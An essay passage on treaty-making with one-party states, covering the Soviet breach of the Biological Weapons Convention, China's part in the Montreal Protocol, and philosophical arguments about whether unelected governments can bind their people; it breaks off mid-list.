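The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect in 1975, whereas Russia broke its promise to Ukraine openly. Moscow had approved the programme responsible at about the time its diplomats were negotiating the text. This is the strongest case for refusing to write treaties with a one-party state. Other governments demanded that Moscow comply, and most also asked for inspections, but none declared the convention void.

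### A British idea and a Soviet draft

Britain submitted the first draft, covering only biological weapons, on 10 July 1969. Until then governments had mostly discussed biological and chemical weapons together. According to the U.S. Department of State, the United States backed the British approach, arguing that many states kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them and would not give them up without firm assurances. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally, and the following February he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

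Washington therefore had little to lose when Moscow presented its own draft on 30 March 1971. Guhin wrote the same day, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, that the Soviet text "appears very similar" to the British one. Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that a treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted alone. The Americans agreed to work from the Soviet draft. They planned to reject clauses implying that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces had used in Vietnam.

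Britain was unhappy with the superpowers' changes to its proposal. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* lists newspaper headlines from August 1971 reporting that London refused to sponsor the joint draft and asked for changes, as did Canada. In November a Foreign Office minister, Joseph Godber, told Parliament that the final text "stems directly from a Soviet redraft". According to Hansard (1971), the official record, he said that the British version had expressly banned the use of these weapons and gave the UN Secretary-General a part in handling complaints of use. He still called the result the best available compromise. Britain had a better opportunity than any other government to object to the Soviet regime itself, because a one-party state had partly displaced it as author, but it complained only about the clauses.

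The convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, along with the weapons to deliver them. Parties had nine months to destroy any they held. The ban depends on purpose because a vaccine laboratory may need the same microbe as a weapons laboratory, and outsiders cannot always tell the two apart. A party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other two depositaries, could veto an investigation.

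The convention does not provide for inspections. This was not a Soviet condition, since the British draft did not provide for on-site inspectors either. Kissinger explained that effective inspection would be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". American agencies also doubted that biological weapons had much military use, so they accepted complaint procedures as good enough.

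The Senate committee delayed the convention for two years while it argued with the administration about tear gas and herbicides. In his *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* in December 1974, Fred Iklé warned the committee that compliance was difficult to check in "relatively closed societies". He argued for ratifying anyway because the weapons were of dubious military value and morally repugnant, and because a ban would discourage a secret race to develop them. He added that nobody should treat the convention as a precedent for other arms agreements. Six days after Iklé's warning, the Senate approved the convention by 90 votes to none, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117* (1974).

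### What Moscow hid

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* that Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to start a much larger programme. A secret 1971 order called for a new organisation, Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company. The programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

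Very few Soviet officials knew about the country's biological weapons programme. Zilinskas writes that it was more secret than the nuclear one, because the convention was about to make it illegal. KGB officers told the scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some listeners thought this was crude propaganda, but senior officers may have believed it. The United States had let foreign reporters watch it destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

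In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). By the Soviet count, 96 people fell ill and 66 died. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The first report abroad had almost no details and appeared that October in a Frankfurt-based Russian-language newspaper with close ties to Soviet émigrés, according to the National Security Archive.

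Western intelligence agencies had gathered a good deal of evidence by the mid-1980s, but Western leaders acted only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher then confronted Gorbachev. Internal papers that the journalist David Hoffman (2010) published show Soviet leaders debating how to handle the cover-up while Washington and London protested. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, had been deputy head of Biopreparat and could describe far more of it than Pasechnik could.

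Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, ordered an end to offensive work on 11 April 1992 and admitted that year that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. No other superpower leader has so fully admitted to breaking an arms treaty. Officials under Vladimir Putin have since returned to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

### The visits that followed

*The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), by the British weapons inspector David Kelly, describes how the three depositary governments tried to settle the matter among themselves. Their status as depositaries helped because it gave London and Washington a special responsibility to raise the violation and made it awkward for Moscow to refuse to discuss it.

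| Date | Visitors | Sites | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Americans and British | Four Biopreparat institutes | Hosts closed some laboratories, claiming quarantine, and senior officials contradicted their own staff |
| December 1991 | Soviets, with British observers | Four American sites | The visitors saw derelict equipment from before 1969 and said the United States had mothballed its programme |
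| November 1992 | Americans and British, observing a Russian inquiry | Pasechnik's old institute | The observers asked the questions, and the Russians found nothing wrong |
| October 1993 and January 1994 | Americans and British | Four non-military Russian sites | The two sides disagreed about where each site ended |
| February and March 1994 | Russians | Three American sites and a British vaccine company | The drug company Pfizer, which owned two of the sites, objected strongly |

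In September 1992, between the second and third rounds, the three governments issued a joint statement. Russia said it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research budget by 30 per cent, according to the text published by FAS. It also agreed to visits to any non-military site at any time.

The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had reported about the places he knew, but Russia never opened its military laboratories. In London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia did not reciprocate, and Kelly says its presentation in Moscow that October fell well short of what the others expected. By then Russia was insisting on narrow definitions of a site and a limit of two days per visit. But the last recorded step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American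 Secretary of State never answered. The United States had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed.

Russians chose Yeltsin in a contested election in June 1991, but his government later could not or would not open laboratories that the army controlled. So the end of one-party rule led to a confession and a partial inspection, but did not make the programme transparent.

### How other parties responded

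The Soviet breach was serious enough for article 60 of the Vienna Convention to apply. It lets the other parties to a treaty suspend or end it by unanimous agreement after a material violation. A state that the violation especially affects can also suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. These remedies depend on what a party did and would have applied equally to a democracy. No party to the Biological Weapons Convention used them, and none has ever withdrawn.

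In March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, the United States publicly asked the Soviet Union about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Soviet diplomats blamed tainted meat, and the conference ended by reaffirming the convention. Sweden wanted a way to investigate complaints that would not depend on the Security Council. France and China, the two best-known holdouts, joined in 1984, after the American accusations had become public. The convention now has 189 parties.

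The Reagan administration came closest to declaring that the convention had failed. From 1984 it officially reported that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. In 1986 Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee that the convention was deficient beyond repair, because nobody could verify compliance and advances in biology were making the weapons more attractive. Feith blamed both the treaty's terms and Soviet conduct, but the United States remained a party. American credibility had also suffered from an earlier charge that Soviet allies were spraying toxins, known as "yellow rain", in South-East Asia. Several scientists concluded that the substance was bee droppings. Without inspectors, governments had no agreed way to tell whether an accusation was sound.

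According to Voteview, Senator Steve Symms sponsored the failed May 1988 proposal to delay the INF Treaty until the President certified that Moscow was obeying the bans on biological and chemical warfare. We now know that Symms was right about the biological programme and that the President could not honestly have certified this. But even Symms asked only that Moscow comply, which the existing Soviet government could in principle have done.

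Most other parties wanted to add the verification that the convention lacked. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their laboratories, and in 1991 they asked experts to study ways of checking compliance. In 1994, two years after Yeltsin's admission, they set up a group to draft a binding protocol. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin jointly urged its completion in September 1998 (The American Presidency Project, *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention on the Prohibition*, 1998). Russia, which had inherited the Soviet violation, was therefore still helping to write the protocol, with public encouragement from the United States.

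### Who stopped the protocol?

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, after more than six years of talks. That month Edward Lacey of the State Department told a congressional subcommittee that it "would not improve our ability to effectively verify compliance", according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol* (2001). Inspectors could easily miss a biological weapon because even a small quantity can matter militarily and a state can make it quickly. The Clinton administration had accepted the same facts but reached a different conclusion. Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, testified that the protocol would not solve the problem but would make biological work more open, which she thought worthwhile, according to International Information Programs.

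American officials had other reasons too, including worries about defensive research and business secrets, according to the National Security Archive. Pfizer's anger over the Russian visits had spread through the American drug industry, and Kelly believes it contributed to the rejection. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported that Washington also did not want outsiders examining some American biodefence work whose legality under the convention was questionable.

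In *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, Rissanen (2002) followed the collapse of the Geneva talks. John Bolton, the American under-secretary for arms control, said his government would "flatly oppose" flawed arrangements, and by September 2002 the United States was resisting even the annual meetings it had once proposed. Meanwhile, it was accusing other states of cheating, and in April 2002 it declined to certify that Russia was complying. Rissanen argues that by making these accusations, the United States unintentionally made the case for inspectors, who could have tested its claims. The American objection that inspections would miss violations is serious, but without inspections a government that distrusts Moscow has to rely on defectors.

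### Would a free press have caught it?

This history is the basis for the best practical argument against writing treaties with one-party states. A treaty without inspectors depends on someone inside each country noticing a violation and being able to report it. In a democracy, that person might be a scientist talking to a newspaper, a legislator reading a budget or a local doctor puzzled by a run of deaths. In the Soviet Union, the KGB could silence all of them. The same treaty therefore constrained the United States more tightly, and a Soviet negotiator could sign a strict ban knowing that only the United States was likely to be caught breaking it.

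American cases give this argument some support. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders. In September 2001 the New York Times exposed secret biodefence projects, including one from 1997 to 2000 in which a contractor studied Soviet-designed bomblets. The government called the work defensive, while critics thought it came close to breaking the convention. According to Rissanen's diplomatic sources, the United States had not reported the projects in its annual declarations to other parties.

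A free press can be slow, though. In 1950 the US Navy sprayed bacteria it thought harmless over San Francisco to see how they would spread, and newspapers did not report it until 1976. India's government hid the preparations for its 1974 nuclear test from the Indian press. The test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Petrovsky's tour also suggests that openness reassures a rival only if the rival believes what the visitors are shown.

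Political scientists have tested whether democracies keep their treaties more often, with mixed results. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) studied military alliances between 1816 and 1944 and found that when war came, democracies broke their alliance promises less often than other states. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) studied whether states came to the aid of allies at war and found democracies less reliable. They suggested that changing majorities make it harder for an elected government to honour its predecessor's commitments.

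Evidence from outside military affairs suggests that the rule of law predicts whether governments keep their agreements better than democracy does. Beth Simmons (2000) studied whether governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments kept that promise between the late 1960s and the 1990s. Governments with a strong rule of law kept it more often, but more democratic governments did no better once Simmons allowed for the rule of law. Jana von Stein (2005) re-examined the same commitment and argued that much of the apparent effect of signing arose because the governments that signed were already inclined to comply.

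The kind of dictatorship may also matter. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks (2014) found that, after the Second World War, regimes dominated by one man, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other governments, including dictatorships in which a party could restrain its leader. Pursuing a weapon does not always violate a treaty, but Iraq was a party to the NPT when it did so. The finding gives some reason to worry less about a collective party leadership than about a personal ruler, though the Soviet biological weapons programme grew under a collective leadership.

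None of these studies tests the closed-society argument directly, and researchers can count only the violations they know about. A scholar coding Soviet behaviour in 1978, for example, would have had no good reason to record a breach of the biological convention. If closed governments hide violations better, they will look more compliant in the data than they are, so finding no difference between regimes would not refute the argument.

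Democracies also leave treaties or fail to meet their terms, but usually in the open. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving the notice the treaty required. It also missed its 2012 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons and finished only in 2023, reporting its progress along the way. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Other parties can respond to a public withdrawal, whereas the Soviet Union benefited from other states' restraint for seventeen years while ignoring its own promise.

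On this evidence, the closed-society argument is sound as a warning about treaties without verification, but it has much less force as an objection to Soviet authorship. A one-party state that had joined a treaty written by others could have built Biopreparat just as easily, and keeping Moscow out of the drafting would have left it with a weapons programme and no treaty obligation to end it. Authorship might have mattered if Soviet negotiators had kept inspectors out of the convention, but Kissinger's memorandum shows that the Americans did not want them either. The Soviet redraft did drop the British procedure for complaints about the use of biological weapons. That procedure might have helped with an attack, but it would not have uncovered a hidden laboratory.

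### Compliance since 2020

In each annual compliance report from 2021 to 2025, the US State Department assessed that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Moscow denies. The department made the same charge against North Korea in those reports and raised concerns about China's biological research. The US government does not publish most of the evidence, and no international body can check it.

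In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and became the first party to the convention to take a formal complaint to the Security Council. On 2 November only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. No government had tried this procedure against the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed an investigation.

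A month later the ninth review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The conference's president, Leonardo Bencini, said that nothing would be ruled out, including verification and legally binding measures. Dando and Whitby (2024) thought rapid progress unlikely given the state of international relations. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on two less controversial proposals, to review new science and to help poorer countries with peaceful biology. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027, and Russia will attend it as a depositary.

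## How did China come to share in writing the Montreal Protocol's rules?

China had no part in drafting the Biological Weapons Convention, but since 1990 it has helped write the rules of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It began a year after its army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, so the Protocol is the best test of whether other governments minded sharing rules with Beijing in particular. The United States objected at various times to the funding and to China's status as a developing country, but free elections in China would not have settled either objection.

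The protocol controls chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under the text that governments adopted in Montreal on 16 September 1987, industrial countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by 1999. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer. Members also had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the protocol, and later to stop buying products that contained them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers as others joined.

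### One delegate in Montreal

Experts did most of the drafting at three sessions between December 1986 and April 1987, in talks run by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The attendance records for the three sessions are in UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), *List of Participants* (1987) and *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), and none of them lists China. A Soviet official, Vladimir Zakharov, was a vice-chairman at all three sessions.

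China attended the final conference as a full member, whereas India only observed. A list that UNEP (1987) drew up ten days beforehand names one delegate for China, Wang Zhijia, whose costs UNEP was helping to pay, and eleven for Japan. China had no seat on the drafting committee, which consisted of Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the United States, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987).

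The Soviet Union got more out of the conference. One clause let a country add the output of factories it was already building to its 1986 production figure, if national law had approved them before 1987. The clause suited the Soviet five-year plan, so the way a communist government ran its economy helped shape the text. The US Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0 in March 1988, two months before Helms challenged Gorbachev's signature on the INF Treaty.

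### What China asked for

China did not sign the protocol. Its factories were starting to make refrigerators by the million, and the limit of 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person was far below what Americans then used. Western companies owned most of the technology for making substitutes. In 1989 Chinese delegates proposed an international fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover the cost of switching. That September China joined the Vienna Convention, the general treaty on the ozone layer to which the protocol belongs, so it evidently accepted the protocol's aim despite objecting to its terms.

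Other governments wanted China to join because of the ozone-depleting chemicals it might later produce and use. In June 1990 UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, told ministers that the protocol's existing members accounted for more than 90 per cent of the world's production and use of these chemicals, but that two industrialising countries outside it had over a third of the world's people. He plainly meant China and India, and thought there could be no meaningful protocol without incentives for such countries.

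### What changed in London

Fifty-four members met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990, and 42 other states, including China, came as well. China had no vote, but the members badly wanted it to join, which probably gave it more influence than a vote would have done. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) sets out the bargain:

1. Industrial countries would stop using CFCs altogether by 2000, and developing countries would do so ten years later.
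2. Industrial countries would pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching. The fund would start with $160 million over three years and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined.
3. A committee of seven donor and seven recipient governments would run the fund. If they could not agree, a decision would need two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group.
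4. A developing country that did not receive enough money or technology to comply could notify the other members, who would suspend any proceedings against it while they decided what to do.
5. The trade bans would stay, and would extend to the chemicals that London added to the list.

UNEP's *Decision II/8* required this money to come on top of existing aid, so donors could not relabel what they already gave.

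The London Amendment also changed how members vote on faster timetables. Under the 1987 text, a two-thirds majority could bind every member to a faster timetable if it included countries that consumed at least half of the controlled chemicals. This favoured the industrial countries, which used most of them. The amendment replaced the consumption requirement with a requirement for majorities among both developing and industrial countries, so developing countries acting together could now block a change.

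The Indian delegate said afterwards that the original protocol had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. China's delegate spoke only of "useful progress". Both delegates promised to recommend the result to their governments. China joined the amended protocol on 14 June 1991, and UK Parliament's *Montreal Protocol* lists it among the first fifteen countries to ratify the London Amendment.

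China has since had a larger share in making rules for Americans than the Soviet Union ever had under an arms treaty. Once a chemical is on the list, the members can vote to phase it out faster, and their decision binds all of them, including the United States, without another vote in the Senate. Anyone who holds the regime objection should find this especially troubling. A federal appeals court had a similar worry in 2006, when it refused to treat the members' decisions on exemptions for a pesticide as enforceable American law. The court thought that doing so might give an international body power to legislate for the United States, and its reasoning would have been the same if every member had been a democracy.

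### A year after Tiananmen

When the London meeting opened, Western governments still had sanctions on China over the 1989 Tiananmen killings. The United States had suspended arms sales and official contacts, the European Community had banned arms sales, and both had helped to hold up World Bank loans. Anyone who thought the Chinese government had lost its right to share in making rules because of the killings had a good opportunity to say so at the meeting.

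UNEP's account of the London debate covers deadlines, patents and money. It is a poor guide to what delegates privately thought of China's government, because it seldom names speakers and diplomats tend to keep complaints about other governments out of meetings about chemicals. A member of Congress or a human rights group may have objected elsewhere, but China still joined on the terms it wanted.

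Western governments went on punishing China in other ways while inviting it into the protocol. In July 1990, less than two weeks after the London meeting, the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies agreed in Houston to keep their sanctions on China but to consider letting the World Bank lend it money for environmental projects. They treated the environment as an exception to a policy that was otherwise about how the Chinese government treated its people. That October, the US House of Representatives voted to attach human rights conditions to China's normal trade terms, so legislators had not forgotten Tiananmen.

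South Africa's presence in London supports the same conclusion. The UN General Assembly still excluded its delegation as unrepresentative, but the ozone meeting accepted the delegates' credentials, treated South Africa as an industrial country, and set its contribution to the fund at $282,442 a year.

Taiwan had more trouble because of the recognition objection. Taipei could sign the test ban in a friendly capital, but it had no such option here because the UN Secretary-General was the sole depositary. A Taiwanese research institute attended the London meeting as an observer, alongside Greenpeace and Du Pont. Taiwan cut its use of CFCs anyway, partly to protect its exports from the trade bans.

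### What Washington objected to

The American government nearly stopped the fund in May 1990, when it refused to support the proposal at talks in Geneva for reasons unrelated to Tiananmen. The environmental writer Donella Meadows (1990) complained that the United States had made itself "an international pariah" for the fourth time in six months. Time's *Letting the Earth Breathe Easier* reported that China and India would not sign as long as the refusal lasted.

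President Bush gave way in June under heavy criticism at home and abroad. The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, set out the terms in *Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu* (1990), without mentioning China. The administration would accept a fund because scientists understood the cause of ozone loss, the planned measures would work, and the cost was "reasonable and predictable". It wanted the World Bank to run the fund, with rules on who controlled the money and how members voted. Above all, it wanted the fund to set no precedent.

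The American share was only $13.3 million a year, so the precedent probably mattered more to Washington than the money. Governments were about to negotiate a climate treaty, and developing countries were likely to ask for the same arrangement there, at far greater cost. The London Amendment therefore provides that the fund is "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental issues. The World Bank ran the investment projects, but under the committee's authority.

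The United States was proposing to pay for new equipment in Chinese factories through the same bank whose loans to China it had been obstructing. An opponent of the fund could have used this inconsistency to argue against it, but the White House's public objections had been to the fund's terms: money, control and precedent.

### The CFC-11 case

The most serious known breach in China involved CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. China had officially ended production for such uses in 2007, and the rest of the world was due to do so by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had been about 13,000 tonnes higher since 2012, an increase of roughly a quarter, and that the extra gas probably came from East Asia.

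Two monitoring stations downwind of China, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, helped to locate the source. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) combined measurements from both with wind models to work out where the gas had come from. They estimated that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from countries that no station was well placed to observe.

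Meanwhile, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam companies. Eighteen admitted using CFC-11, and some said it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternative. Chinese officials answered that inspectors had found only small illegal producers, which could not explain such large emissions. But they also raided workshops, prosecuted offenders and promised to build their own monitoring network. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their pre-2013 level by 2019.

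People who distrusted China's compliance were therefore partly right. Either Chinese officials did not know what factories in two of the country's most industrial provinces were doing, or some of them knew and did nothing. But the known offenders were companies breaking Chinese law, whereas the Soviet government had run its biological weapons programme itself. Chinese CFC-11 drifted over South Korea and Japan, where scientists could measure it without Beijing's permission, so censorship within China could not easily hide the emissions.

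Detection still took years, and a similar problem continues with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes when factories make a common refrigerant. At a meeting in Nairobi, experts reported a considerable gap between the emissions governments declare and the amounts in the air (Kantai, Nyingi and colleagues, *MOP 35 Highlights*, 2023). China opposed setting emission limits, saying that nobody could apply them universally. Emissions have since fallen but were still well above the declared figures in late 2025, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. Better regional monitoring was on the agenda again in July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*).

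### Kigali, and whether China is a developing country

In October 2016 the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry had adopted to replace CFCs. HFCs do little harm to the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. The United States, Canada and Mexico had proposed the change every year since 2009. According to Dialogue Earth's *China's shifting stance on hydrofluorocarbons*, more than 110 countries had wanted an agreement of this kind, but China, India and Brazil had kept the talks from advancing.

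Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping helped to break the deadlock in June 2013, when they met at the Sunnylands estate in California. They agreed to work together, and with other countries, to phase down HFCs through the protocol. This rule owes more to an understanding between the United States and China than any other in this history. India took longer to persuade. Under the final timetable, industrial countries cut their use from 2019, China and most developing countries freeze theirs in 2024, and India and a few others do so in 2028.

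The US Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022, after both parties had become much more hostile to China. Nine months earlier, Congress had passed a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang, the region where China had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Thirty-four senators could have blocked the amendment if they thought such a government should not help write American environmental rules.

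The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27. All the opponents were Republicans, and some complained that the amendment gave China special treatment. Senator Shelley Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, supported it because Congress had already passed a law in 2020 to cut HFCs on nearly the same schedule (*Treaty Document No. 117-1*, 2022). Just before the final vote, senators voted 96 to 0 to add a declaration that China "is not a developing country". They also required the Secretary of State to propose taking China off the protocol's list of developing countries before the members' 2023 meeting.

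The US State Department made the proposal, and the meeting in Nairobi began with an argument about whether to discuss it. China's delegate wanted it taken off the agenda as an attempt to politicise the protocol. Kantai and colleagues report that Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau said only a country itself could ask for a new status, and that the Gambian delegate called the proposal "trivial politicking". Countries had changed status before, but always at their own request. Australia and Canada defended the American right to raise the proposal, while Japan said that the fund should take account of countries' economic growth. The chairman left the item in brackets on the agenda while delegates discussed it privately.

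China's developing-country status matters because of the fund. Chinese companies have received more than a billion dollars from it, over a third of the total, according to Dialogue Earth. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports that the members agreed at Nairobi to put in almost another billion dollars for all recipients, the most they had ever provided. CEI, a free-market group in Washington, has since argued in *No more taxpayer dollars for environmental treaties* that the United States should stop paying until China loses that status.

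The Senate's condition may have been about more than wealth, because the senators named only China, although Singapore and South Korea have the same status under the protocol and are much richer per head. China's size is a good reason to single it out, and rivalry is probably another. The change would have moved China from the recipients' group to the donors', requiring it to pay and to make its cuts sooner, but China would still have helped write the rules.

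### Why the regime objection may be rarer here

The table sorts the main objections. The last column gives what answered each one, or what would have.

| Who objected | Complaint | Kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, before 1990 | The 1987 text discriminated against developing countries | Power | Money, and a majority of each group in votes |
| China, before 1990 | Switching would cost too much | Terms | The fund |
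| United States, 1990 | The fund might set a precedent or escape donors' control | Terms | The no-precedent clause and the equal committee |
| Scientists and campaigners, from 2018 | Chinese companies were using banned CFC-11 | Trust | Enforcement and better monitoring |
| US Senate, 2022 | China enjoys easier terms than it should | Terms | A change of status |

China's share of the authorship was also small. Nearly a hundred governments attended the London meeting, and many of them, such as those of Syria, Jordan and Zaire, had no better claim to represent their people than China's did. Anyone who rejected the London Amendment because of China would have had to object to those governments too, and to reject most other global treaties for the same reason. Someone could have rejected the INF Treaty because of Soviet authorship without having to reject those other treaties, because the INF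 Treaty had only two authors.

The payments seem to have given China's critics an easier complaint than the regime objection, though one might have expected that objection when Western taxpayers were buying equipment for factories in a dictatorship. A senator who detests the Chinese Communist Party can vote to stop sending it money without taking a position on who may write international law.

The trade bans made it costly for China to stay out. Democracies also had a reason to let China in, because CFCs spread around the world wherever people release them, and Americans and Europeans would have suffered if they had refused China a place. Nuclear fallout also harms people far from its source, which helped to make the test ban popular. But a government that cheats on an arms treaty may gain an advantage in a war, so its rivals have good reason to ask what kind of government it is. A foam factory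 in Shandong that uses banned CFCs adds slightly to everyone's risk of skin cancer over several decades, including in Shandong, and other countries have time to find it and demand that China shut it down.

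## Must the authors of international rules represent their people?

Hardly any politician rejected these treaties because the Soviet or Chinese government was unelected, but some philosophers think an unelected government has no right to make rules for anyone. Philosophers disagree about whom a government represents when it signs a treaty, and about how much that matters if the treaty does good.

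### Can a dictator sign for anyone?

Fernando Tesón, the legal philosopher who wants to change treaty law, makes the most direct case. Tesón (1992), in *The Kantian Theory of International Law*, defends Immanuel Kant's view that international law and justice at home are fundamentally connected. Applied to treaties, the argument runs like this:

1. Only persons have rights in the end. States have rights because they act for persons.
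2. A government is therefore an agent, like a lawyer who signs a contract for a client.
3. Agents need authority from the people they act for. A government gets it by winning free elections and respecting its citizens' rights.
4. A dictator has no such authority, so the dictator's envoys have none either.
5. Treaty law should therefore stop letting those envoys bind the state.

In some cases, it seems plainly right that a deal doesn't bind people if whoever made it didn't represent them. If a swindler sells your house, you don't have to move out. In 1927 the Russian émigré lawyer Alexander Sack argued that when a despot borrows money for his own purposes, the people should not have to repay it after he falls. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has similarly criticised the rule that lets whoever holds power sell a country's oil.

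Loans and oil sales come at the people's expense, whereas the test ban took very little from Soviet citizens. Only their government could explode a hydrogen bomb, so the treaty mainly restricted the people's agent. Tesón could reply that the government had still given away the country's freedom to test, which belonged to its people. But cancelling the treaty for that reason would be an odd way to protect them, because it would release the government from its promise not to expose them to fallout.

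Tesón's rule would have stopped both the test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention from taking effect. The test ban needed ratification by its three original parties, and the convention by its three depositaries. The Soviet Union was one of the three in each case.

Suppose a treaty could still take effect with only the Soviet signature void. If "void" means that the United States and the Soviet Union never had an agreement, neither was bound to the other. Moscow could have resumed nuclear testing in the air, and it would have broken no promise to Washington by running the secret biological weapons programme that Boris Yeltsin admitted to in 1992. The United States would still have been bound by its promise to Britain, Japan and the other democracies that joined, but no Senate would have approved a promise to Britain to stop testing while the Soviet Union continued.

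The other possibility is that only the unrepresented people can reject a treaty their government signed. Contracts with children often work this way, since the child may back out but the adult may not. The Vienna Convention treats defective consent similarly. Under this rule, a later, representative Russian government could have cancelled the Soviet treaties, but Russia kept them after 1991. The rule is fairer, but it gives American opponents of the treaties no argument against them.

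Someone sympathetic to Tesón might suggest that a treaty signed by a dictator should bind the dictator but lapse when the regime falls. That rule would have ended the Soviet Union's arms treaties in December 1991, just when other governments were most worried about losing track of Soviet weapons.

Deciding which governments qualify is also a problem. Vidmar (2023), in *Democracies and Non-Democracies*, writes that nothing in treaty law prevents authoritarian states from making treaties, "and rightly so". He argues that events since then have counted against the liberal theories of the 1990s, and points to Hungary and Poland, which many commentators had stopped counting as democracies. Under Tesón's rule, a dispute over whether a country is a democracy would put its treaties in doubt. Lawyers would have to decide, for example, whether Russia was democratic enough in 2010 to sign New START.

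Vidmar was reviewing Tom Ginsburg's *Democracies and International Law* (2021), which found that democracies are much more likely to include a procedure for settling disputes in treaties with authoritarian states than in treaties with one another. One would expect this from governments that worry about whether the other side will keep its promises but assume that it can make them. Vidmar suspects that some of Ginsburg's results reflect wealth, since most of the democracies in the study are rich and can afford good treaty lawyers.

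Kant himself was less strict about treaties than Tesón is. *Perpetual Peace* (1795) says that every state should have a republican constitution, but it begins with rules for states as they then were, most of them monarchies. One of these rules forbids peace treaties that secretly reserve grounds for a future war. The rule would make little sense if treaties signed by kings were not binding.

### Judging the rules by what they do

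Buchanan and Keohane agree with Tesón about dictators but reach a different conclusion. They hold that an illegitimate state has "no legitimacy to transfer" by consenting, but they don't require every state's consent, since that would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. So on their view, the Soviet signature doesn't affect a treaty's moral authority.

The consent of democracies counts for more. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights go on consenting to it. They don't think this is enough, partly because a poor democracy may be unable to afford to stay out, and partly because voters tend to ignore foreigners. An institution should also pass three tests:

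- **Minimal moral acceptability:** it must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it must provide something that people could not get without it, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
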